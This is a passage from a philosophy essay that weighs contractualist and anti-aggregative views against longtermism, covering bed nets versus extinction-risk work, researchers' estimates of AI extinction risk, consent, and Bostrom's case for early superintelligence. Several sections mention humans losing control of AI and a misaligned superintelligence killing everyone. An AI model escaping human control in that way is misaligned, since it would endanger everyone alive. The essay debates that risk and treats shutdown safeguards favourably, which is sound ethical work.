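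Curran applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Only Harry can help, and otherwise the child will probably suffocate. The road is fairly dangerous and Harry can't see far along it, so if he crosses there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross. If so, he may not refuse to take a tiny risk of death to spare someone else a large one, and a claim against the tiny risk is not relevant to a claim against the large one. Some object that people might judge differently in a more abstract case, such as entering a low-risk death lottery to stop someone choking. Curran thinks everyday cases deserve more weight, especially if we want a theory we can use.

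Risky Rescue is convincing about Harry, but he is the only person his decision puts at risk. Suppose that crossing the road would expose a country of 100 million people to a one-in-two-million chance of destruction. Many people who think he must accept the risk for himself would hesitate to say that he should accept it for all of them. Curran could reply that the test compares people one at a time, but the two sides disagree about whether that is the right way to treat small risks to many people.

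### No outcome with fifty deaths

The ex post view looks more promising for the research. The argument would be that 100 citizens will die if Arthur treats the patients, while fifty citizens and the ten patients will die if he funds the research, so funding it leaves him with forty fewer deaths to answer for. Curran accepts this argument for a version of the case in which each citizen runs the risk independently, because Arthur could then be practically certain of saving about fifty people.

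In the original case the risk is correlated, so the catastrophe kills either everyone or no one. Arthur's donation has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving the whole country, and otherwise it saves nobody. The ex post view discounts each citizen's complaint by the improbability that the donation makes a difference. This leaves 100 million complaints, each with one two-millionth the strength of a complaint against certain death. They are as weak as they were ex ante, so without aggregation the patients' complaints again prevail.

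Curran thinks the citizens' complaints are still irrelevant under limited aggregation because of what Arthur could say to the patients. He could tell them that helping them would mean about fifty other deaths if the risks were independent, but with a correlated risk he would have to admit that, if he had helped them, almost certainly nobody else would have died. The sacrifice test gives the same result, since I may not leave someone to die merely because saving them would raise my own risk of death by one in two million.

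All four combinations therefore favor the patients, but the ex post verdict depends heavily on how correlated the people's risks are. Suppose the 100 million people live in groups whose members survive or die together, and each group's risk is independent of the others'.

| People in each group | Chance that the donation saves anyone | Number it saves if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 100% | About 50 |
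| 50 | 63% | Usually 50 or 100 |
| 5,000 | 1% | Almost always 5,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 100 million |

In every row the expected number of lives saved is fifty, and each citizen's own risk falls by one in two million. But with a relevance threshold of one-fiftieth, limited aggregation applied ex post favors the research in the first two rows and the patients in the last two. The only reason Arthur could give a citizen for no longer helping is that other people's risks had become more closely tied to that citizen's own.

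Curran doesn't find this difference troubling. In her view, an expected number of deaths matters morally only as a guide to what we expect to happen, and so to how we could justify what we do. Arthur expects to save people in the first row and nobody in the last. Her argument is most persuasive when we imagine him explaining himself to the patients, and less so when we imagine him explaining himself to each citizen, whose prospects are the same in every row.

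### High starting risks and the flight path

Curran argues that the strength of a person's claim depends only on how much their risk is reduced. It therefore doesn't matter that longtermists believe some real risks are much larger than the very small one Arthur's country starts with. If the country's risk were 10% and the donation cut it to 9.99995%, each citizen's claim would still be one two-millionth as strong as a claim against certain death. The reductions are small mainly because we have so little control over the distant future, whatever the size of the original danger. She allows that money left in trust might benefit future people quite reliably, and that even small improvements in their prospects might deserve extra weight if they are likely to be very badly off. Her argument doesn't cover cases where we could substantially reduce a large risk to people alive today.

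Another objection, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, concerns the order of the steps. Curran discounts the complaints first and then asks which are relevant. If Arthur judged relevance first, he would compare deaths with deaths, and every citizen's complaint would count. He could then discount the complaints and add them up, and fifty expected deaths would outweigh ten.

Curran answers with the example of a proposed flight path over a remote island. The new route would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the island's only resident to a tiny risk of being hit by a falling plane. The route seems acceptable. But if we judge which harms are relevant before discounting them by their probability, we have to compare a delay with a death, and the passengers' time no longer counts. By the same reasoning, we could never impose any risk of death, however small, for the sake of convenience.

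### Francis's opposite verdict

The flight path is a good objection to Kowalczyk's proposal, but Francis avoids it. He uses a person's expected loss to decide how far their claim can exclude other people's claims, and their worst possible loss to decide whether their own claim stays relevant. If the islander's risk is one in ten million, the expected loss is about two minutes of life, which is too little to exclude the claims of passengers who would each save an hour.

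Under the same rule, Arthur should fund the research. Each citizen gains only about ten minutes of expected life but could lose all 350,000 hours, so the patients' claims can't exclude theirs. The citizens' claims then add up to 17.5 million hours, compared with 3.5 million for the patients.

Francis, writing with Curran's earlier paper in mind, also rejects the charge of disrespect. It may be disrespectful to mention headaches to someone who is dying, but each New Yorker could lose just as much as each Texan. So Francis thinks that protecting the eight million New Yorkers from their small risk of death instead of saving the 100 Texans shows the Texans no disrespect, even if it is the wrong choice.

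Francis does have to give up the sacrifice test for risks, since Harry must cross the road even though his own claim is relevant. This seems a minor concession, because we can instead explain Harry's duty by how tiny his expected loss is compared with the child's.

Curran's ex ante argument holds only if we are willing to save Ted instead of the 800 New Yorkers, and her ex post argument holds only if correlation can make a claim irrelevant. Both conditions are hard to accept, so Francis has the stronger argument about Arthur.

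But under Francis's rule, a risk of death remains relevant however small it is. This is troubling because a one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophe would then outweigh the ten patients if it threatened enough people. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran counts it as an advantage of ex post contractualism that it blocks such reasoning. Her example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. Even though you think the promise is almost certainly false, paying has the higher expected value if the benefit is large enough.

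### The volcano above the city

Curran doesn't insist that her conclusion counts against longtermism. She thinks a plausible moral theory should forbid letting one person die to spare others a delay, and should at least permit work on catastrophic risks. Perhaps no theory can consistently do both. People who find the second requirement more obvious can treat her argument as a refutation of anti-aggregative views.

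Curran illustrates this problem with a public project. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would use up the money for treating Donald, who is dying in a faraway city. Contractualism favors treating Donald on both the ex ante and the ex post view. Yet governments often prepare for disasters like this, and most of us think they should.

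Curran tries two ways of defending the volcano project without also defending longtermism. The first is to judge whole programmes of disaster prevention rather than single projects. One project with a 0.05% chance of saving a city will probably save nobody. With 2,400 independent projects, the chance of saving at least one city is about 70%, and with 6,000 it is about 95%. Arthur's research has a one-in-two-million chance of success, so a programme would need about six million equally promising projects, each aimed at a different risk, for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Curran concludes that longtermists can't use this defence in practice.

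She also sees its limits. A complaint discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's, so a strict contractualist would have to reject a programme with a 70% chance of saving a city, though limited aggregation could permit it. Someone could also justify a project that contributes nothing by attaching it to a programme that is already likely to save lives.

The second defence depends on why the chance of success is low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives if there is an earthquake, and the longer they stand, the more likely they are to go through one. Attempts to shape the distant future, however, might not work at all, and waiting longer does not remove that doubt.

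This distinction is useful, but it doesn't count against all work on AI catastrophes. An emergency shutdown system that would reliably stop a dangerous AI is more like an earthquake-resistant building than an attempt to steer the next thousand years. A contractualist who accepts the second defence therefore has some reason to support such safeguards, if the emergency is likely enough to happen eventually.

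### From contractualism to bed nets

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* uses the same kind of reasoning to advise donors. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Most cost-effectiveness studies in this field try to maximise expected value per dollar. The paper argues that contractualists should instead maximise something like the relevant claims met per dollar, with each claim weighted by its ex ante strength.

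The argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms that are otherwise certain rather than a much larger number of tiny ones.
2. The same goes for large and tiny reductions in the probability of equally grave harms. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Removing the others' risk would save two lives in expectation, against half a life for Amy, but Amy's claim is far stronger than any of theirs.
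3. Bed nets reduce some people's chance of death by much more than work on extinction risks does.

The second step allows limited aggregation, since 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of death could outweigh one person with a 50% chance.

For the third step, Rethink Priorities adopts the common assumption that an effort to reduce extinction risk might cut it by one basis point, or one in 10,000. The assumption is ambiguous. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from asteroids at one in a million, so a cut of one basis point can only mean a ten-thousandth of that risk, or one in ten billion. For a larger risk, it could mean a cut of 0.01 percentage points. That would raise every living person's chance of survival by one in 10,000, which amounts to 800,000 expected lives across 8 billion people. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI work would take priority if the risk of extinction were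 high enough and donors could reduce it enough, but doubts that most people hold such views.

The claims of future people are weaker still on this account, because any particular person is so unlikely to be born. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even if we knew who the parents would be, the odds against any given child would be immense. Curran's argument doesn't need this extra discount, which has an implausible implication. If a company buried poison that was certain to kill a thousand people in 2150, no particular future person would have more than a minute claim against it. Rethink Priorities considers the reply that we owe a justification to future people whoever they turn out to be. It rejects this reply because contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and most people don't care about justifying themselves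 to the far future. But distant victims could have a serious complaint even if people care too little about them.

### Do bed nets pass the test?

Several readers objected that the argument doesn't support bed nets either. One gave the example of Mary, who will certainly die of a rare disease unless 330 million Americans pay $3 each to cure it. For about the same money, each of them could buy a bed net. The nets might save tens or hundreds of thousands of lives, but each would lower its recipient's risk of death only slightly. On the ex ante view, Mary's claim is by far the strongest.

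Rethink Priorities anticipates part of this problem by comparing a donation to choosing recipients at random from a large group, where it is virtually certain that several will benefit. But that is an ex post consideration, and the argument assumes the ex ante view. Suppose each net lowers a child's chance of dying by 0.3 percentage points, and a donor pays for 1,000 nets to be distributed at random among a million children. Before the draw, the donation lowers each child's chance of dying by three in a million. If a rival project really did cut everyone's risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, each person's claim to it would be 33 times as strong.

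One reader suggested counting any chance of death as relevant to any other, and Bob Fischer, who co-wrote the piece, welcomed the idea. It would support funding bed nets, because their many small benefits could then be added together and weighed against Mary's life. But Francis defends the same principle, and it also allows the small benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe to be added together. To support the nets but exclude the AI work, contractualists would need to set a threshold between the two and justify placing it there.

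Fischer also made a more modest case for the argument. He accepts that the preference for identified victims is a bad result, but thinks every moral theory has bad results. He treats contractualism as one of several theories worth consulting, so a donor who gives contractualism some weight has a reason not to spend everything on extinction risks. This conclusion is reasonable but much weaker than the title suggests.

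Even investigating which people to help can look wrong on the ex ante view. Suppose we are sure to help one person, and research would leave us equally likely to help that person or either of two others. The first person's chance of being helped falls by 67 percentage points, while each of the others gains only 33, so the view rules out the research. But suppose we add the other two people one at a time. The first step takes 50 points from one person and gives 50 to another, which is a tie. The second takes about 17 points from each of them and gives 33 to the third, so the view requires it. Whether the view allows the research therefore depends on how we divide it into steps.

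### Voting, war and other shared efforts

Another reader worried that a society of contractualists couldn't coordinate on problems where no individual makes much difference, such as climate change or war between great powers. Everyone would give their money to people in urgent need instead. Somebody replied that malaria charities can use only so much money, since eventually everybody who needed a net would have one. Even then, contractualists would have to pay for extremely expensive treatments for people like Mary before trying to prevent a war. Fischer answered that people do have weaker claims to action on climate change than to help with starvation or preventable disease, as long as we can do something about the latter.

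Greaves and MacAskill use a similar point against non-aggregative views. A person deciding whether to vote, or whether to fight in the Second World War, gives any other individual only a tiny expected benefit, yet may be obliged to do it. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, replies that limited aggregation requires you to skip the vote if casting it would mean leaving someone to die, but doesn't require you to ignore small benefits in general. Heikkinen adds that people who accept full aggregation also struggle to explain duties to contribute when one person's contribution makes no difference. This problem arises from the number of people who act, and aggregation is about the people an action affects.

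This is a good defence of individual voters, who seldom have to choose between voting and saving someone's life. It works less well for public budgets and charitable donations. That money could nearly always save somebody's life, so the small benefits of reducing the chance of a catastrophe would nearly always face a stronger competing claim.

### High stakes and moderate benefits

Heikkinen also challenges a step in the longtermist argument that Curran does not dispute. Greaves and MacAskill move from the claim that helping the far future is best to the claim that we ought to do it. They rely on the idea that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake, as when we may lie to a murderer to save ten people. Heikkinen points out that in such cases each person we save has at least as much at stake as anyone we wrong. Opponents of aggregation would say we should not leave one person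 to die to prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe, even though the total at stake might be enormous. They can therefore agree that longtermist projects have the best results and still regard them as wrong.

In one of Heikkinen's examples, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would hand cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for AI research. The research has a very small chance of greatly improving a vast number of future lives. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favor the households. But Heikkinen also accepts Frick's point that individual claims are only part of morality, and so has to assume that the expected value of the research isn't overwhelmingly greater. Longtermists think it is overwhelmingly greater, and the example doesn't show what Sarah should do if they are right.

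Heikkinen's other main argument applies even if success is guaranteed. Suppose Lisa can either pay for one life-saving treatment or set up a foundation that will cure a million minor ailments over several centuries. Opponents of aggregation choose the treatment. Heikkinen suggests that humanity's survival may be like the foundation, because it reliably gives a huge number of people a moderate benefit. Being brought into existence may benefit someone, but perhaps less than escaping extreme poverty would.

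This comparison seems doubtful. If existence benefits people at all, eighty good years are surely worth more to someone than a cash transfer. Many people deny that existence benefits anyone, and they would reject the comparison altogether. The comparison also leaves out the people whom extinction would kill, who have the same claims against death as anyone else.

Longtermists could adapt by pursuing only projects that prevent sufficiently serious harms to individuals, which Heikkinen thinks might lead them to focus on futures with extreme suffering. Rethink Priorities also sees some sense in this, since cutting one person's risk of fifty years of torture followed by death from 0.02% to 0.01% might matter more than cutting another's risk of death from 20% to 10%. The second reduction is 1,000 times as large, so the first matters more only if that fate is more than 1,000 times as bad as death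 alone. Rethink Priorities still prefers to help the global poor, because it expects the chance of such a fate to be extremely low. Heikkinen concludes that few real projects would meet the stricter standard, and that longtermists would do better to argue for full aggregation.

### The strongest claims may lie in the future

Moreno's (2022) *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* starts from a stricter view, close to Taurek's, on which five deaths are not worse than one. On this view, if we can save either five people or one, we should give each side a 50% chance, but we should still give priority to people with more at stake, and perhaps to those who are worse off. Moreno points out that this priority at first seems to favor the distant future. Most of the people who will ever live are probably still to come, so the person with the worst life in history probably is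 too. Someone who considers only the strongest individual claim might therefore have to look far beyond the present.

The argument reverses when we consider our chance of saving anyone. Moreno compares a ship and a disease, each threatening 1,000 people. In both cases we can lower each person's risk of death by one in 1,000, which saves one life in expectation. The people on the ship will all live or all die, so we have only a 0.1% chance of saving anyone. The patients' risks are independent, so we have about a 63% chance of saving at least one. Moreno thinks AI alignment is like the ship, because a misaligned superintelligence would affect all future people at once.

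It isn't clear that this difference can matter on Moreno's view. Taurek rejected the claim that more deaths are worse by asking for whom they are worse. We can ask the same about the ship. Each passenger gets the same improvement as each patient, so there is nobody for whom saving at least one patient is better. Moreno's ex ante argument doesn't have this problem, because a very small chance of helping someone gives that person only a weak claim.

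Moreno ends up focusing on the near and medium term, perhaps the next few centuries. That period may contain many more people than are alive today, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them. This focus allows work on extinction risks, including those from AI, when the chance of success is high enough to give individuals strong claims.

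## Large risks of death imposed on everyone alive

Curran argues that a tiny reduction in a shared risk gives each person only a very weak claim. But many AI researchers believe that the companies building advanced AI are raising everyone's risk of death by whole percentage points. If these researchers are right, each living person has a substantial claim against the companies, and this conclusion doesn't require adding different people's claims together.

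### Jumping the bridge

Suppose you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, thinks any sane passenger would decline. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5.

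Häggström notes three differences between the two cases. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. The possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater than in the taxi. And the driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people who might die. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. The second point is debatable, because a product that helps millions of people does far more good than saving five minutes.

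The case against jumping is as strong with one passenger in the car as with eight billion. For a passenger with 40 years left, or about 14,600 days, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of 146 days, in exchange for a gain of five minutes. The expected loss would fall to five minutes only if the chance of a crash were about one in four million.

In the AI regulator's units, 146 days is 3,500 hours, or a hundredth of a death. Under the minimax rule, a company that exposed everyone to a 1% risk of death would have to identify someone who would lose at least 3,500 hours if it stopped. Few people would lose that much by going without a better chatbot. The ex ante and ex post views agree here because the catastrophe kills everyone or no one.

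Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project. Three of its physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that this was very unlikely but that more work was highly desirable. We now know it was impossible, but the people who went ahead with the first test in 1945 didn't know that. On Steuwer's view, which counts only objective chances, nobody had a complaint about that risk. An AI model may likewise be certain to turn out safe or certain to turn out deadly, for reasons nobody yet understands. A regulator who followed Steuwer therefore couldn't tell whether people had very strong claims or none.

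### What researchers estimate

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those of a Harvard University audience, whose average estimate before a talk on the subject was about 50%. The researchers' much lower estimates are better evidence of what the field thought, because the audience had chosen to attend the talk.

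Individual estimates vary far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some second-hand estimates, including those of Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Fortune (2026) reported one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The last column of the table shows how much each probability would reduce the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left if the catastrophe killed them at once.

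| Who | Date | Estimate | Outcome and period | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Listed in August 2025 | Below 0.01% | Not specified | Under 1.5 days |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | 2 years |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 4 years |
| AI researchers (mean) | 2023 | 16.2% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | 6.5 years |
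| Yoshua Bengio | Listed in August 2025 | 20% | Not specified | 8 years |
| Geoffrey Irving | Cited in October 2026 | About 50% | Extinction, no time limit | 20 years |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 28 years |

These losses are overestimates if the catastrophe is years away or leaves people alive but powerless. A 10% chance of dying ten years from now reduces the same person's life expectancy by three years rather than four. The estimates are also answers to different questions, and people who worry about extinction are probably more likely to publish one.

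Even so, the regulator's earlier example, with its one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, now looks very optimistic. That chance is the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, and the median researcher's figure is 500 times as high. A catastrophe also needn't kill everyone to give each person a strong claim, because a person's claim depends on their own chance of dying. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 that humans could soon lose control of AI and that "most people could die", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

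### How much risk is acceptable

No one can avoid all risk, and Häggström accepts that a new AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation would be nothing to worry about. He is less sure about a one-in-a-million chance. With eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a great many for one product. But he hesitates to forbid the release on that ground alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses creates the same problem as Pascal's mugging. Comparing people one by one avoids this multiplication. At one in a million, a person with 40 years left to live loses about 21 minutes in expectation, and the question is whether the product is worth that much to them.

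The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages and says his own limit is far below that, though he doesn't give a figure. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

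Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. This assumes that surviving the early releases is no evidence that later ones are safer. If all the models shared one possible flaw, a few harmless releases would be some evidence that the flaw wasn't there.

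A company could also split one release with a 2% risk into twenty updates with risks of about 0.1% each, and claim that every update was well within the limit. Contractualists can answer this because they judge principles rather than single acts. A principle that let companies take a 2% risk as often as they liked would eventually reduce everyone's remaining life expectancy by more than half, so anyone could reject it.

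### Testing a 1% risk against a death

The sacrifice test gives different answers for small and large risks of death. Most of us would say that you may not let a stranger die to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death to yourself. That is the risk of ten car trips, if each trip carries a one-in-ten-million risk. A 1% risk is equivalent to 100,000 trips, or two a day for 137 years. Someone who enters a burning building to save a stranger, with a 1% chance of dying, is a hero, and few people would say that a bystander who stays outside has done wrong.

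So a claim against a 1% risk of death is plausibly relevant to a claim against certain death, while a claim against a one-in-a-million risk is not. Under limited aggregation, if the regulator can either remove a 1% extinction risk or save the ten named patients, everyone's claims count and add up to 80 million expected deaths. If the extinction risk is one in a million, the claims against it don't count, despite the 8,000 expected deaths, and the regulator should save the patients. The threshold for relevance must lie somewhere between these two risks, but the sacrifice test doesn't locate it precisely. The earlier example's threshold of one-fiftieth would exclude even the 1% risk, but that number was invented, and the sacrifice test suggests it is too high for risks of death.

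The minimax rule puts the ten patients first in both cases, since 350,000 hours is more than 3,500. Even Williams's 70% would not change this if everyone had the same number of years left. A large risk to everyone therefore outranks inconvenience, lost time and modest financial losses without adding harms across people, but it doesn't outrank a single certain death.

### Imposing a risk and reducing one

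A developer who creates a 1% risk takes 146 days of life from each person in expectation. A donor who lowers the risk by one in two million gives each person about ten minutes. Curran's reasoning applies to the donor but doesn't excuse the developer. It also doesn't apply to a government that could stop the developer, because this would give everyone back the full 146 days.

People who hope to reduce the risk through research fall between these two cases. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman recently founded. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument appeals to the total, but each person would also gain about 15 days of life expectancy, which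 is much more than Curran allows for. But everyone involved would produce that gain together. If a thousand mathematicians contributed equally, each would add only about 21 minutes to anybody's life expectancy, and someone deciding whether to join them would be in much the same position as Curran's donor.

Many people also think it is harder to justify harming someone than failing to help them. The minimax formula leaves out this distinction, but Scanlon's contractualism can include it, because people may also object to how others treat them. The taxi passengers can complain about a driver who jumps the bridge without asking, but they have no similar complaint against a stranger who could have made the bridge slightly safer but spent the money on something else.

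Developers often reply that if they stop, somebody else will build the same thing. Häggström lists this among their likely motives, but not as an excuse, and compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma (a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated). The ex ante view makes the reply harder to dismiss. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, stopping one company barely changes anyone's prospects, so people have only weak claims against that company. Their claims against the rival are weak for the same reason, even though the two companies together leave everyone facing a 1% risk.

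A contractualist can again argue that everyone could reject a principle allowing developers to impose any risk a rival would otherwise impose, because everyone loses 146 days under it. The developer's reply is stronger if its model really would be much safer than the rival's, because releasing it would then lower everyone's risk. Häggström thinks several AI companies started out believing they would be safer than their rivals, each distrusting the ones before it.

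### Asking everyone's permission

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent, even for an operation that would benefit the patient. Häggström doubts that this rule can extend to technologies that affect everybody. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that consent isn't informed consent unless people can opt out. If eight billion people each had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project, and technological progress would halt. But without a veto, some people bear a risk they never agreed to.

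Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

A majority vote gives everyone an equal say, but it decides by counting people. If 60% of the world agreed, the other 3.2 billion people would face the risk without consenting. Contractualists can avoid both the veto and the head count by asking whether anyone could *reasonably* reject the risk. It is unreasonable to object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance of disaster, because crossing the street is far more dangerous, but reasonable to object to a 1% chance for the sake of slightly better software, even if most other people are willing to take it.

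Young children cannot consent or vote, and they have the most years to lose. Gowers put off thinking about extinction partly because he might come to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, a figure he says isn't extreme in some circles. He wondered whether he could then look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. His question is very close to Scanlon's idea of justifying our conduct to each person it affects. An immediate 30% risk of death would shorten the expected life of a child with 80 years left by 24 years.

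### The people who die while we wait

The taxi passengers would have arrived safely if the driver had waited for the bridge. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today are in a different position because about 170,000 of them die every day and, without a radical change in medicine, the rest will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

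Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, people would live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that everyone dies, building superintelligence raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

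Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly. He argues that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway, and that people alive now would accept some risk of death for a chance at immortality. He adds that nobody can object to risking other people's lives as such, since we all do it when we drive or pass on the flu. In his view, anyone who argues about how large a risk is acceptable is already a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts by their results. This last claim is mistaken, because contractualists who hold the ex ante view routinely compare the sizes of risks without adding them across people.

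Decker also holds that death does not matter to the person who has died. This undermines his own case, because if someone who dies 40 years early has lost nothing, it is hard to see what they would gain from living a thousand years longer.

Bostrom's argument is more of a challenge to contractualists because it doesn't require aggregation. If a 10% risk of extinction comes with a 90% chance of 1,400 more years, the gamble improves everyone's life expectancy. On the ex ante view, nobody has a claim against it, just as no child has a claim against the risky vaccine. Those who reject adding up harms across people could therefore accept a risk that longtermists would think reckless.

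The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom recognises that few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so he uses a formula in which each extra year is worth slightly less than the last. This adjustment seems too small. With the value he takes from health economics for the formula, someone with 40 years left would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of 80 years, and the 97% limit would fall only to about 93%.

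Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Decker assumes the opposite, and neither cites a survey on the question. Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, because patients can refuse an operation, whereas nobody could opt out of superintelligence.

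### Age, illness and the right to object

Bostrom points out that the bargain is better for some people than for others. The next table applies his inequality to people with different numbers of years left, first using his figure of 1,400 years and then assuming that success would give everyone just 20 extra years.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years if it succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, 20 extra years if it succeeds |
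|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 25% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% |

With the smaller benefit, a 50% risk of death would be a good gamble for a person with ten years left to live and a terrible one for a person with 60. Poverty also makes the gamble better, since people whose lives are hard have more to gain from a world of abundance.

These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, but it could also be built later. In most of Bostrom's models, waiting for safety research is worthwhile, though usually only for months or a few years. Waiting is much better for young people than for people who are close to death. Bostrom favors moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

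Suppose the risk from launching is 10% today and would fall to 1% in ten years. A patient with less than a year to live would lose a 90% chance of 1,400 years if we waited, or about 1,260 years in expectation. A healthy 20-year-old is almost certain to survive the decade, and would lose about 126 years in expectation if we launched now. The patient's complaint is ten times as strong, so under the minimax rule we should launch now, even if there is only one such patient and everyone else would be better off waiting.

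Adding up the deaths gives a more cautious answer. Launching today would kill 800 million people in expectation. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, and about another 74 million would die in expectation from the remaining 1% risk. Waiting therefore saves roughly 106 million lives, not counting anyone born later.

A contractualist doesn't have to side with the patient. According to the sacrifice test, a 20-year-old may refuse a 1% risk of death to save a stranger. Launching now instead of in ten years would raise the 20-year-old's risk of dying in the catastrophe by nine percentage points. The patient is asking for a rescue that would put other people, including the 20-year-old, in danger. If imposing a risk is harder to justify than failing to rescue someone, a distinction the minimax formula leaves out, the 20-year-old can reasonably object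 to an early launch and the patient may have to accept the delay.

Some views, including Voorhoeve's, give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The old get the extra weight if being badly off means having few years left, but the young get it if it means having lived only a short time. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

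He also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70 years. On this view, a healthy 30-year-old could lose 40 valuable years in a catastrophe and would gain little from living to 1,000, so they would have a strong objection to any sizeable risk. Bostrom answers that extra years seem worth little today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but we can't infer from it whether the thousandth year of a life would be worth as much as the fortieth.

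### Lives that never begin

Bostrom's paper considers only people who are already alive. In earlier work he conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, in which case a 1% chance of extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives in expectation. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning, but now thinks it is an impractical detour, because there is no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone we love by 2030.

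Contractualists usually leave out people who would never be born, on principle. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because the end of civilisation is an impersonal loss and people who are never born cannot object.

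In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) trace this position to Scanlon and Frick's shared claim that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. They reply that contractualism need not exclude merely possible people. If this is right, such people could have claims of their own, though a contractualist would still have to consider those claims one at a time.

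Leaving out future lives also changes how extinction compares with other disasters. Suppose AI either has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people or is certain to kill 80 million people picked at random. Each person's risk of death is 1% in both cases, so ex ante their claims are equally strong. Ex post, the second case is worse because somebody is sure to die. A longtermist would say the first is far worse because only it could end human history.

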